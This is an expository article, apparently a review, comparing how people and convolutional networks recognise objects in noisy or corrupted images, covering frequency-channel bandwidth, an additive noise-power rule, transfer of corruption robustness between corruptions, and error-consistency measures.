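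When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves. Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, repeated the human experiment with seven people and 200 ms exposures, and also found about 1.5 octaves. If the human width is 1.5 octaves, the networks' channels are still wider, by a factor of about 1.5 to 4, but the claim that they are "at least twice as wide" may not hold for the narrowest networks.

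The network widths are approximate too. Only five threshold values were possible in each band, so networks as different as ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had identical curves.

### Links to shape bias and adversarial robustness

Networks with narrower channels were more likely to choose the shape in cue-conflict pictures. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in this shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity to noise together explained 51%. People had the narrowest channel and chose the shape almost every time. These are correlations across networks that differ in many other ways, and the study did not test whether narrowing a network's channel increases its shape bias.

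Adversarial training provides better evidence about cause, because Subramanian and colleagues compared copies of one ResNet-50 that differed only in how strongly they had been trained to resist attacks. Stronger training widened the channel, which moved the network further from people. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack, and networks with wider channels resisted attacks better.

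That second result depends on the strength of the attack. The main test let the attacker change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range. With a more usual limit of 4/255, or about 1.6%, bandwidth was no longer significantly linked to robustness among these networks. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to even lightly trained networks being able to resist the weaker attack, which left little difference between the networks' scores.

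Subramanian and colleagues suggest that engineers who want robust networks should look for ways to narrow the channel. Resisting an attack and coping with ordinary corruptions are different abilities, so this suggestion can hold even though adversarial training widens the channel while improving resistance to attack. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, the strongest adversarial training lowered average accuracy on corrupted and restyled pictures.

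### A rule for mixtures of noise

If an observer has a fixed channel, thresholds for separate bands should predict the threshold for any mixture of them. Suppose the channel passes a fraction $g_b$ of the noise power in band $b$, and accuracy depends only on the total noise power that gets through. Noise with variance $v_b$ in each band then brings accuracy down to 50% when

$$\sum_b g_b v_b = K,$$

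where $K$ is a constant for that observer and those pictures. When only one band contains noise, the threshold is the standard deviation $T_b$ at which $g_b T_b^2 = K$, so $g_b = K/T_b^2$. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\sum_b \frac{v_b}{T_b^2} = 1.$$

Each band uses up a share of a fixed budget, and the observer reaches threshold when the shares add up to 1.

Here are invented thresholds for two observers.

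| Band centre, cycles per image | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, narrow channel | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Threshold, broad channel | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of phase-scrambled noise power | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of white noise power | 1% | 5% | 19% | 75% |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 in the 28-cycle band uses $0.08^2/0.10^2$, or 64%, of the budget for both observers. With the remaining 36%, the narrow observer can tolerate noise of 0.12 in the 56-cycle band, since $0.12^2/0.20^2 = 0.36$, but the broad observer can tolerate only 0.06.

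The last two rows show how the power of each noise is spread across frequencies. White noise has the same power at every combination of horizontal and vertical frequency. On a plane with those two frequencies as axes, an octave is a ring around the origin. The next octave up is a ring with twice the radius and twice the width, so it has four times the area and, for white noise, four times the power. The power of phase-scrambled noise falls with the square of frequency, which cancels this growth, so every octave has about the same power.

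For a noise with total standard deviation $s$ and a share $p_b$ of its power in each band, the rule puts the threshold at

$$s = \Big(\sum_b p_b/T_b^2\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

The narrow observer tolerates 0.16 of phase-scrambled noise and 0.26 of white noise, because most of the power in white noise lies at 112 cycles per image, where noise has little effect on this observer. The broad observer tolerates 0.10 of either, because its channel covers all of the noise. The broad observer's disadvantage is therefore larger in white noise than in phase-scrambled noise, and Jang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between networks and people.

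The channel's position matters as much as its width. A narrow channel centred on 112 cycles per image would make white noise the worse of the two.

### The rule applied to measured channels

Neither study tested this derived prediction. Jang and colleagues measured thresholds for two broadband noises, while Subramanian and colleagues measured them for separate bands of noise, with different people and mostly different networks. A direct test would measure all of these thresholds in the same observers, which takes little work when the observer is a network.

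Still, we can put the published channels into the rule to see how much of the reversal they account for. ResNet-50's fitted curve is centred on 39 cycles per image, almost exactly where people's is, and is about four octaves wide. Its threshold in the top band works out at about 0.06, while people's is above 0.16. As before, we assume that white noise has four times the power in each successive octave.

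In Jang and colleagues' results, the ratio of tolerance for white noise to tolerance for phase-scrambled noise was 1.9 times as large for people as for networks. For people and ResNet-50, the rule predicts a factor between 0.9 and 1.4. The exact value depends on the five human thresholds that lay beyond the strongest noise Subramanian and colleagues tested. If people tolerate far more fine noise than that, but not much more coarse noise, the prediction is close to 1.4.

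So the channels measured in 2023 predict a smaller difference than the one observed, and possibly none. This result is too rough to reject the rule, because ResNet-50 wasn't one of Jang and colleagues' eight networks and because thresholds were recorded in factors of two, so rounding alone could change the prediction considerably. Still, it means a wide channel can't yet count as the explanation of the reversal, even though it has an effect in the right direction in the invented example.

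### Does noise power add up?

The rule's most questionable assumption is that the channel stays the same whatever the noise. Suppose an observer could recognise a dog equally well from coarse or fine detail, and always used whichever was cleaner. Noise in either band alone would not impair recognition, so both single-band thresholds would be very high. The rule would then predict that the observer could tolerate a lot of noise in both bands together, but such noise would leave no clean detail to use.

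Oruc, Landy and Pelli, in *Masking reveals channels for second-order letters*, tested whether people switch to less noisy frequencies when identifying letters. People had to say which of five letters they saw, and the letters differed from the background only in the contrast of a fine striped texture. For each cut-off frequency, the experimenters measured how much the threshold rose with noise below the cut-off and with noise above it. If power adds within a fixed channel, the two rises should sum to the rise caused by white noise, which contains both parts. If people switch to the side of the cut-off with less noise, the sum should be smaller. Oruc and colleagues concluded that people did not switch.

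Earlier work on ordinary letters had come to the same conclusion. Majaj and colleagues found in 2002 that people kept using the same channel even when filtered noise covered it and left other frequencies clean, according to *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel* (Young and Smithson, 2014).

But in *Letter identification*, Oruc and Landy later tested four strengths of noise and found that people did switch when the noise was strong enough. They argue that the noise in the 2002 study was too weak to make switching worthwhile. The rule may therefore hold only for weak noise. This is a problem for predicting object recognition thresholds, which lie at high noise levels. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, pictures at the white-noise threshold had nearly three parts noise to one part signal.

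Noise can also move the channel when there is no cleaner band to escape to. Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, measured the channel in three ways, with themselves as the three observers. For letters of one size they got these results:

| Method | Centre, cycles per letter | Width, octaves |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the letter, no noise | 2.6 | 0.67 |
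| Filter the letter, add white noise | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Filter the noise, leave the letter intact | 3.2 | 2.1 |

For the largest letters, adding white noise raised the filter's centre frequency by a factor of 1.75, so weights measured in one kind of noise are not quite right for another. In their introduction to a collection of papers on visual noise, Allard, Faubert and Pelli say that one open question about noise methods is whether added noise changes the tuning of the filters that the experimenter wants to measure.

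The widths measured in the same three people differ threefold between methods, which is as large as the difference between people and many networks. Subramanian and colleagues used one method for both people and networks, so their comparison avoids this problem. But the one-octave width for people comes from one procedure and shouldn't be compared with a network's width measured by another.

### Why people have a narrow channel

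Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, asked whether a narrow channel is needed to explain the results for letters. An observer that uses every frequency can still look selective if it sees some frequencies poorly, and people are most sensitive to middle frequencies. When Oruc and Landy gave an ideal observer an equivalent limitation, by adding more noise at the frequencies people see poorly, it showed letter channels like people's.

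Networks don't have this handicap, because they receive every pixel at full strength, so part of the difference in width may come from the human eye rather than from how people recognise objects. A narrow channel also doesn't limit which frequencies people can use. Oruc and Landy cite earlier experiments in which people who were shown only one band of frequencies identified letters about equally efficiently whichever band it was.

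The handicap depends on viewing distance, so a person's channel does too. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* reports that for letters from 0.07 to 10 degrees high, in several fonts and alphabets, the channel's frequency grows as the 2/3 power of the number of lines per degree. Making a letter four times as large therefore raises the channel's frequency in cycles per letter by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, about 1.6. Yancy and colleagues found the same law for photographs 3, 6 and 12 degrees wide.

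People who sit closer to the screen should therefore rely on finer detail within the picture, where white noise has more power. By the additive rule, they should do relatively worse in white noise than in phase-scrambled noise. A network has a fixed number of pixels and no viewing distance. In Subramanian and colleagues' online experiment, each person chose how far to sit from the screen, so the human centre of 40 cycles per image is an average over unknown viewing distances.

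The 2026 experiment tested no networks. Jang and colleagues tested eight, all from 2015 or earlier, and by 2021 the best networks were outperforming people in uniform noise, which is also white. The reversal is therefore well established for older convolutional networks but may not hold for newer ones. Neither study included multimodal models that answer in words.

### Corruptions that are not added noise

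Blur adds no noise power, so every $v_b$ is zero and the rule predicts no harm. A natural fix is to treat blur as a loss of signal in each band and weight the losses by the observer's channel. Young and Smithson tested a version of this idea on letters, using three kinds of blur that occur in real eyes. All three shifted people's channel to lower frequencies. The loss of image quality at each frequency did not predict this shift, so the model fitted the data only when the channel was allowed to move. Predicting a threshold for blur therefore requires measuring the channel under that blur, which leaves little reason to predict the threshold rather than measure it directly.

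Occlusion is further from the rule's assumptions. A sticker over a dog's head and the same sticker over the grass beside it have similar frequency content, but only the first hides part of the dog. The effect of occlusion depends on where it falls, which a sum over frequency bands doesn't capture.

Salt-and-pepper noise falls in between. Turning a fraction $p$ of the pixels black or white at random produces, on average, the original picture with its contrast multiplied by $1-p$, plus random variation that is independent from pixel to pixel. With $p = 0.2$, contrast falls to 80% of its original value, and the added variation has a standard deviation of 0.22 where the picture is mid-grey and 0.30 where it is black or white. For the rule, this is roughly white noise on a lower-contrast picture.

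By this rule, uniform, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise should be equally harmful at equal power relative to the signal, because all three have flat spectra. This seems about right for people. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between people's accuracy curves for four kinds of noise, though they matched the noises by visible damage rather than by power.

The prediction fails completely for some networks. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance in uniform noise. No set of weights on frequency bands can produce that result, because both noises spread their power over the bands in the same way. What the network learned must depend on something other than the noise's spectrum, such as the distribution of brightness values. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged.

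## Whether robustness to one corruption carries over to another

The ResNet-50 that learned to handle salt-and-pepper noise did not improve on uniform noise, which is a failure of transfer. Correlation is a separate claim, that observers who do well on one corruption also tend to do well on another. Either claim can be true without the other, as these invented networks show.

| Network | Noise, % correct | Blur, % correct | Blur after training on noise, % correct |
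|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| F | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| G | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| H | 50 | 60 | 60 |

Among networks A to D, the noise score doesn't help predict the blur score, but training on noise raises each network's blur score by 10 points. The two scores correlate perfectly among networks E to H, even though training on noise doesn't improve their blur scores. A common cause could explain that correlation. For example, H might do better than E on both corruptions because it learned from more photographs.

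Shen and colleagues found that people's average accuracy was about the same in four kinds of noise, but we can't tell from these averages whether the people who are best in one kind are also best in another.

### Training on one distortion at a time

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues trained nine copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one version of the photographs: colour, greyscale, low contrast, low-pass filtered, high-pass filtered, phase noise, rotated, salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise. They then tested every copy on all nine versions, at one intermediate strength of each distortion.

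The copies beat people by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on. On other distortions, they did sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse than the copy trained on ordinary colour photographs. On both uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, every copy that had not trained on that type of noise was close to chance.

Networks trained on uniform noise and one other distortion performed better, even on a few distortions absent from training. But these networks were trained for 200 passes through the photographs instead of 100. A network trained for 200 passes on uniform noise alone also improved on that noise, so longer training may explain much of the gain.

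Two more networks were trained on eight of the nine versions, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on those eight but scored only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise, where guessing would give 6.25%. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%, so the noisy images still contained plenty of usable information.

The people in this comparison had only about ten minutes of practice. Their scores show that people can cope with unfamiliar noise, but not that training a person on one type of noise would help with another.

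### Noise training that did carry over

Jang and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2021. They took copies of their pretrained VGG-19 and trained each one further on both clean photographs and noisy ones at an SSNR of 0.2. The noise was Gaussian (a white noise) for one copy, phase-scrambled for another, and both types for a third. They created the test distortions following the methods of the 2018 study.

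Training on Gaussian noise made the network better than an ordinary VGG-19 at recognising objects in salt-and-pepper noise. Training on phase-scrambled noise made it better on high-pass filtered pictures but somewhat worse on low-pass filtered ones. Training on both kinds of noise brought the same benefit without making the network worse on low-pass filtered pictures. However, training on only one of the two did not prepare the network for the other.

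These results make sense if the network learns which spatial frequencies to rely on. Training on Gaussian noise should also help with salt-and-pepper noise, according to the additive rule for noise power. Phase-scrambled noise hides more of the coarse structure, so a network trained on it may learn to rely on fine detail, which only the high-pass filtered pictures keep. Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

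Another VGG-19, trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories with both types of noise, recognised vehicles in real bad weather better than an ordinary VGG-19 did. The two networks did equally well on clear pictures, but the noise-trained one did significantly better on pictures that human raters had judged moderately or strongly noisy. The test was small, with 102 bad-weather photographs of eight types of vehicle, but it showed that noise training can also help with natural distortions.

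Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half the photographs in each batch. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 of the brightness range worked best. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean photographs barely changed (from 76.1% to 75.9%).

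| ImageNet-C corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50, % correct | After Gaussian noise training, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 |
| Low contrast | 39 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 |

The network gained 33 percentage points on impulse noise, a corruption that is almost the same as the salt-and-pepper noise on which the 2018 networks had failed. The benefit was much smaller on corruptions other than noise, where average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The three types of noise in ImageNet-C account for about six of the ten points by which the overall average rose.

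Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network to generate whatever noise confused the classifier most. Accuracy on snow was 39% when this noise was correlated across neighbouring pixels and 36% when it was independent from pixel to pixel. They attribute the difference to the correlated noise looking more like snow.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

Rusak and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, so the type of network can't explain why the 2018 networks failed. Training from scratch isn't enough to explain it either. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) trained networks from scratch on single ImageNet-C corruptions and found that learning one noise carried over well to other noises. Starting from a trained network may still increase the benefit, because Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they started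 from scratch.

A lack of clean photographs in training may also help explain why the 2018 networks failed on unfamiliar noise. Laugros and colleagues left half of each batch clean, as Rusak and colleagues did, whereas most of the 2018 networks trained on no clean colour photographs. But the two networks trained on eight of the nine versions still failed on the noise left out, even though clean colour photographs made up about an eighth of their training. A larger share might have helped.

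The remaining factor is the strength of the noise. Rusak and colleagues say the 2018 study used "vastly higher noise severities". The studies describe noise in different units, but dividing the standard deviation of the noise by the contrast left in the photograph puts them on a common scale. The 2018 study reduced contrast to 30% before adding noise, which makes the same noise more than three times as strong on this scale. The figures ignore clipping, which cuts off pixel values beyond black or white.

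| Training noise | Noise relative to remaining contrast |
|---|---|
| Rusak and colleagues, Gaussian | 0.5 |
| Jang and colleagues, Gaussian at SSNR 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Geirhos and colleagues, uniform, eight levels | 0, 0.06, 0.10, 0.19, 0.38, 0.67, 1.2, 1.7 |
| Geirhos and colleagues, salt-and-pepper, eight levels | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5, 2.4, 3.8, 7.5, 32 |

The remark is right about salt-and-pepper noise, but only two of the eight levels of uniform noise were stronger than the noise that Jang and colleagues used successfully. The two failures may therefore have different causes.

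A network trained on uniform noise and tested on salt-and-pepper noise probably faced stronger noise than it was used to. If the intermediate test level changed 20 to 35% of the pixels, that level was 0.9 to 1.5 on this scale, more than most of the uniform noise in training.

In the other direction, the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise may have learned a shortcut. At 30% contrast, every pixel of the photograph lies between 35% and 65% of the brightness range, so a fully black or white pixel must be noise. The network could learn to ignore those pixels and use the rest, which are unchanged. This doesn't help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel. The shortcut would also be less reliable at full contrast, because photographs contain black and white areas.

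Jang and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used the same photographs for training and testing. That may have inflated the high scores, but it makes the failures more striking, since the networks couldn't recognise familiar photographs in a new kind of noise. The scoring may also exaggerate the conflict. The 2018 comparison used one strength of each distortion, while Jang and colleagues tested several, and a network can improve in weak salt-and-pepper noise while staying near chance in strong noise.

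These studies differ in too many ways to establish the cause. A useful experiment would repeat the 2018 training, changing only the contrast of the photographs and then only the strength of the noise.

### How similar the training images are to the test images

If transfer depends on similarity, we should be able to predict it from a measure of similarity. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built one. They passed photographs through a trained network before and after a change, such as a rotation, and recorded the average difference in its last hidden layer. This gives each change $a$ a list of numbers, $f(a)$. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption $c$ is then

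$$d=\min_{a}\big\lVert f(a)-\bar f_c\big\rVert,$$

where $\bar f_c$ is the average list for the corruption and the minimum runs over 100,000 changes sampled from the training scheme.

The formula uses the closest sample rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

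They then trained a small network under 512 schemes, one for each combination of nine simple changes, and tested it on 15 corruptions of small photographs. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, possibly because it varies so much from photograph to photograph that the network's features represent it badly.

This finding weakens many claims about robustness to unseen corruptions. A researcher can leave motion blur out of training but include overlaid, slightly shifted copies of a photograph, which look much like motion blur. In one experiment, geometric changes of this kind greatly improved accuracy on motion blur, while colour changes did not help. When Mintun and colleagues built a new set of corruptions that were, by their measure, very different from the usual ones, popular training methods helped much less, though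 some still helped.

The same concern applies to *BIRD* (2025), which tests whether one network can pass its robustness on to another. The first network trains on 15 corruptions, and the test uses four others, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Since the 15 already include three noises and four blurs, success on speckle noise and Gaussian blur would show only that robustness carries over between similar corruptions.

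Training can also make networks more robust to corruptions without using corrupted images, so robustness does not depend only on how similar the training and test images are. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) describes a method that multiplies a network's weights by random factors during training. The method improved small networks' performance on every corruption tested without lowering their accuracy on clean images.

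Mintun and colleagues call their measure perceptual similarity, but it measures similarity in a network's features. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look alike to people but may be far apart in those features. If so, similarity could determine whether robustness carries over in people as well as in networks, even though corruptions that look alike to people are not always close in a network's features.

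### Networks that do well on both

Laugros and colleagues measure how much two corruptions have in common with what they call the overlapping score. They train three copies of a network: copy 0 on clean pictures only, copy 1 with corruption 1 added, and copy 2 with corruption 2 added. Let $R^{m}_{c}$ be the accuracy of copy $m$ on corruption $c$, as a fraction of its accuracy on clean pictures. The score is

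$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{1}_{2}-R^{0}_{2}}{R^{2}_{2}-R^{0}_{2}}+\frac{R^{2}_{1}-R^{0}_{1}}{R^{1}_{1}-R^{0}_{1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the tested one. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its accuracy on blurred images. Training on blur raises this to 90%, and training on noise raises it to 60%, so noise training provides a quarter of the gain from blur training (10 points out of 40). If blur training also provides a quarter of the gain from noise training on noisy images, the score is 0.25.

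In ImageNet-C, noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, overlapped with one another. Two other corruptions, a border of uniform brightness around the picture and a square that hides part of it, did not overlap with any corruption in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment, a training method that distorts pictures inside another network, reduced a ResNet-50's error on noise, blur and pixelation from 81% to 59% of AlexNet's, but error on pictures partly hidden by a square rose from 63% to 72%.

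The score measures transfer, although Laugros and colleagues describe it as an estimate of correlation. In a second paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), they tested whether the two are related. They calculated the scores for 40 corruptions with a ResNet-18 and sorted the corruptions into six groups. Five groups had a clear theme (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth was a mixture. They then measured how much accuracy 21 existing networks lost on each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for two in different groups.

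So transfer between corruptions in one small network predicted which corruptions would have correlated robustness across many other networks. This isn't fully independent evidence, because several of the 21 networks had trained on distorted images. If training on noise also helps with a related corruption, including a few noise-trained networks will itself create a correlation between robustness to the two.

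The grouping can help in choosing corruptions for a test set. Laugros and colleagues compared how well artificial test sets predicted robustness to other kinds of change, such as sketches or unusual viewpoints. Sets of six corruptions gave an average correlation of 0.716 if they covered all six groups and 0.668 if they covered only two. Larger balanced sets reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. But ImageNet-C better predicted accuracy losses on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet.

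More recent evidence seems to point to stronger correlations. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a single score for predicting how well a model will do on unfamiliar images. Across 27 models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.891 or 0.892 for the noises in ImageNet-C, 0.929 for brightness and 0.756 for low contrast. When one score has correlations $a$ and $b$ with two sets of accuracies, those accuracies must correlate with each other by at least

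$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

For Gaussian noise and brightness, this gives at least 0.66, far above the 0.10 that Laugros and colleagues found between groups.

The results probably differ mainly because *STAMP* uses accuracy, while Laugros and colleagues first subtract each network's accuracy on clean pictures. A generally better network scores higher on almost everything, so any two accuracies correlate. That correlation helps predict whether a network will work in fog, but the loss in accuracy is more informative about whether handling two corruptions depends on the same ability.

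Robustness to blur may also vary separately from robustness to other corruptions in newer kinds of network. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Tu and colleagues tested 84 versions of CLIP on ten corruptions and found that the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

### People who do well on both

Jang and colleagues tested the same 20 people in white noise and in phase-scrambled noise, so their data allow a first look at correlation across people. SSNR thresholds were on average 0.06 lower in white noise. The reported test statistic implies that this difference had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across people, so nearly everyone tolerated white noise better.

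This also means that adding 0.06 to a person's white-noise threshold predicts their phase-scrambled threshold with a typical error of 0.02. But people's phase-scrambled thresholds may not vary by much more than that. If their standard deviation is also 0.02, guessing the group average for everyone works just as well. The paper's other statistics imply a standard deviation of at most about 0.03, so the rule could reduce the error by at most a third compared with guessing the average. The trial data are public, so the correlation between the two thresholds is easy to calculate.

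Comparing the human pattern with the networks' would take more corruptions and more people. A good choice would be two corruptions from each of several groups, such as Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian and motion blur, and low contrast and dim lighting. If people resemble the networks in the 2021 study, their thresholds should correlate within pairs but hardly at all between them. With 20 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide to tell a strong correlation from a negligible one. With 100 people, the interval narrows to between 0.34 and 0.63.

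The experiment also has to measure each threshold twice, on different photographs, because measurement error weakens correlations. If $r$ is the true correlation and $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the reliabilities of the two thresholds (the share of the variation between people that isn't measurement error), the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}.$$

If two thresholds are measured with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 between them would appear as about 0.52. A standard network has no internal noise, so without a correction for reliability, people's abilities could look less closely related than the networks' only because people's thresholds are noisier.

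A wider range of ability also tends to produce higher correlations, and a set of networks that runs from AlexNet to the latest models varies far more than a group of students with normal eyesight. The fairest comparison would use networks whose thresholds vary about as much as people's. Experimenters should also measure people's eyesight and their accuracy on clean pictures, since poor eyesight or inattention could raise several thresholds at once.

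The strictest test is to predict an observer's threshold for one corruption from their thresholds for the others. The experimenters would learn the rule from some of the observers, apply it to new ones, and compare its error with that of guessing the group average. They could also test the rule learned from people on networks, and the reverse. If the thresholds are related in the same way in people and networks, the rule should still work after allowing for their different averages.

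Measuring transfer in people requires training them. This is feasible, since Jang and colleagues cite studies in which adults became much better at telling faces apart in noise over several sessions. A human version of the 2018 experiment would give one group practice on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise and another the same amount of practice on clean pictures, then compare how much each group's threshold in uniform noise improved.

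## Whether people and networks fail on the same images

A threshold averages over photographs, so two observers can have the same threshold for every corruption and still fail on different photographs. These invented results give the lowest SSNR at which each of three observers recognises each of four photographs.

| Photograph | Ana | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
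| Teapot | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Owl | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Couch | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Ana, network A and network B have the same psychometric function, and each recognises half the photographs at an SSNR of 0.25. But at that level Ana and network A recognise the elephant and the teapot, while network B recognises the owl and the couch.

### A noise threshold for every photograph

In a second experiment, with 20 new participants, Jang and colleagues measured a threshold for each of 800 photographs. Each trial began with pure white noise. The SSNR then rose by 0.025 every 400 ms until the participant pressed a key and chose one of 16 categories. A correct answer earned up to 200 points at the start but only 6 once the picture was clear, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Participants were right 90.3% of the time. A photograph's threshold was the average SSNR at which they stopped the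 display, counting only correct answers.

Jang and colleagues tested the noise-trained VGG-19 described earlier and a copy given the same amount of further training on clean pictures only. They showed each network every photograph in 50 noise patterns at each of 20 SSNR levels. They then fitted a curve to the results for each photograph to find the SSNR at which the network was right 90% of the time.

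The clean-trained network's thresholds correlated with people's at r = 0.24 and the noise-trained network's at r = 0.53. The two networks therefore explain about 6% and 28% of the variation in human thresholds (r²). Noise training made the network much better at predicting which photographs people find hard.

The correlation depends on how the thresholds vary from image to image, not on their overall level. If a network needed exactly half as much signal as people on every image, its thresholds would still correlate perfectly with theirs.

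The correlations may slightly overstate how closely the networks match people. Jang and colleagues left out 77 photographs for one network and 84 for the other, either because the network didn't reach 90% correct even without noise or because it tended to give that photograph's category as its answer to pure noise. The correlation therefore excludes any photograph that people recognise easily but the network can't recognise at all, which would be a serious disagreement. But the human thresholds also depend on how cautious people were and how fast they pressed the key, which could lower the correlation for reasons unrelated to vision.

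After each answer, people also painted over the parts of the picture that had helped them. Jang and colleagues compared these areas with the pixels that contributed most to each network's answer. Both networks relied on much the same areas as people when the SSNR was 0.8 or higher. In heavier noise, only the noise-trained network did.

### What the human ceiling measures

Jang and colleagues compare these correlations with a human ceiling of 0.94. To calculate it, they split the 20 people at random into two groups of ten, averaged each photograph's threshold within each group, and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this for 10,000 random splits.

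Averaging over ten people cancels most of what is peculiar to each of them, such as one person's familiarity with schooners. Two groups therefore agree far better than two individuals do. If every two people correlate at $r$, the averages of two groups of $k$ people correlate at

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $k=10$ and $r_k=0.94$, this gives an $r$ of about 0.61. We can convert the other correlations in the same way to compare a network with a single person on equal terms.

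| Observer | Correlation with the average of the people | Correlation with one person |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained VGG-19 | 0.24 | about 0.19 |
| Noise-trained VGG-19 | 0.53 | about 0.42 |
| One other person | about 0.77 | about 0.61 |

The estimates are rough because they assume that all pairs of people agree equally well and because they ignore the wrong answers that Jang and colleagues dropped.

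The right ceiling depends on what the network is supposed to model. A perfect model of the average person could reach about 0.98 against the average of all 20 participants, far above the noise-trained network's 0.53. To pass for one more participant, a network would have to reach about 0.77. The noise-trained network falls short of that too, but by less than the published comparison of 0.53 with 0.94 suggests.

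### Error consistency

Measuring a threshold for every photograph takes a special procedure, and this one covered only white noise. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure that needs only one answer from each observer to each image. They followed the psychologist David Green, who argued in 1964 that psychophysics should predict responses on single trials, not just averages.

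Their measure, error consistency, is Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong answers. Psychologists and doctors already used kappa to measure how far two raters agree beyond chance. If two observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their successes are independent, the expected share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share actually observed, error consistency is

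$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose Ana gets 80 of 100 noisy photographs right and a network gets 70 right. By chance they would agree on $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3$, or 62%, of the photographs, but they agree on 72 of the 100. The next table shows the counts, with the numbers expected by chance in brackets.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
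| Ana right | 61 (56) | 19 (24) |
| Ana wrong | 9 (14) | 11 (6) |

So $\kappa = (0.72-0.62)/(1-0.62)$, which is about 0.26. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and a negative value means they share fewer failures than expected by chance.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks, mainly on clean photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict pictures (one object's shape with another's texture). On the cue-conflict pictures, people had an average kappa of 0.33 with one another but only 0.07 with a ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by the brain, agreed with people no better than the ResNet-50 did, and its kappa with the ResNet-50 was 0.71. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, but their agreement with people was close to chance on line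 drawings and cue-conflict pictures.

### How accuracy and bias distort kappa

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance from two observers' accuracies, but those accuracies still limit the values it can take. Two observers who get different numbers of pictures right must disagree on some of them. Ana and the network in the example can agree on at most 90 pictures, so their kappa can't exceed 0.74. If a person gets 50% right and a network 10%, the highest possible kappa is 0.20. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 however many errors the other makes.

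*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), which compared networks with monkeys, argues that the low agreement between people and networks in the 2020 results came at least partly from large differences in accuracy, and that biased decisions may have inflated the agreement between networks. In an extreme case, two networks that answer "bottle" to every picture are right on all the bottles and wrong on everything else, so their kappa is 1 even though neither has recognised anything.

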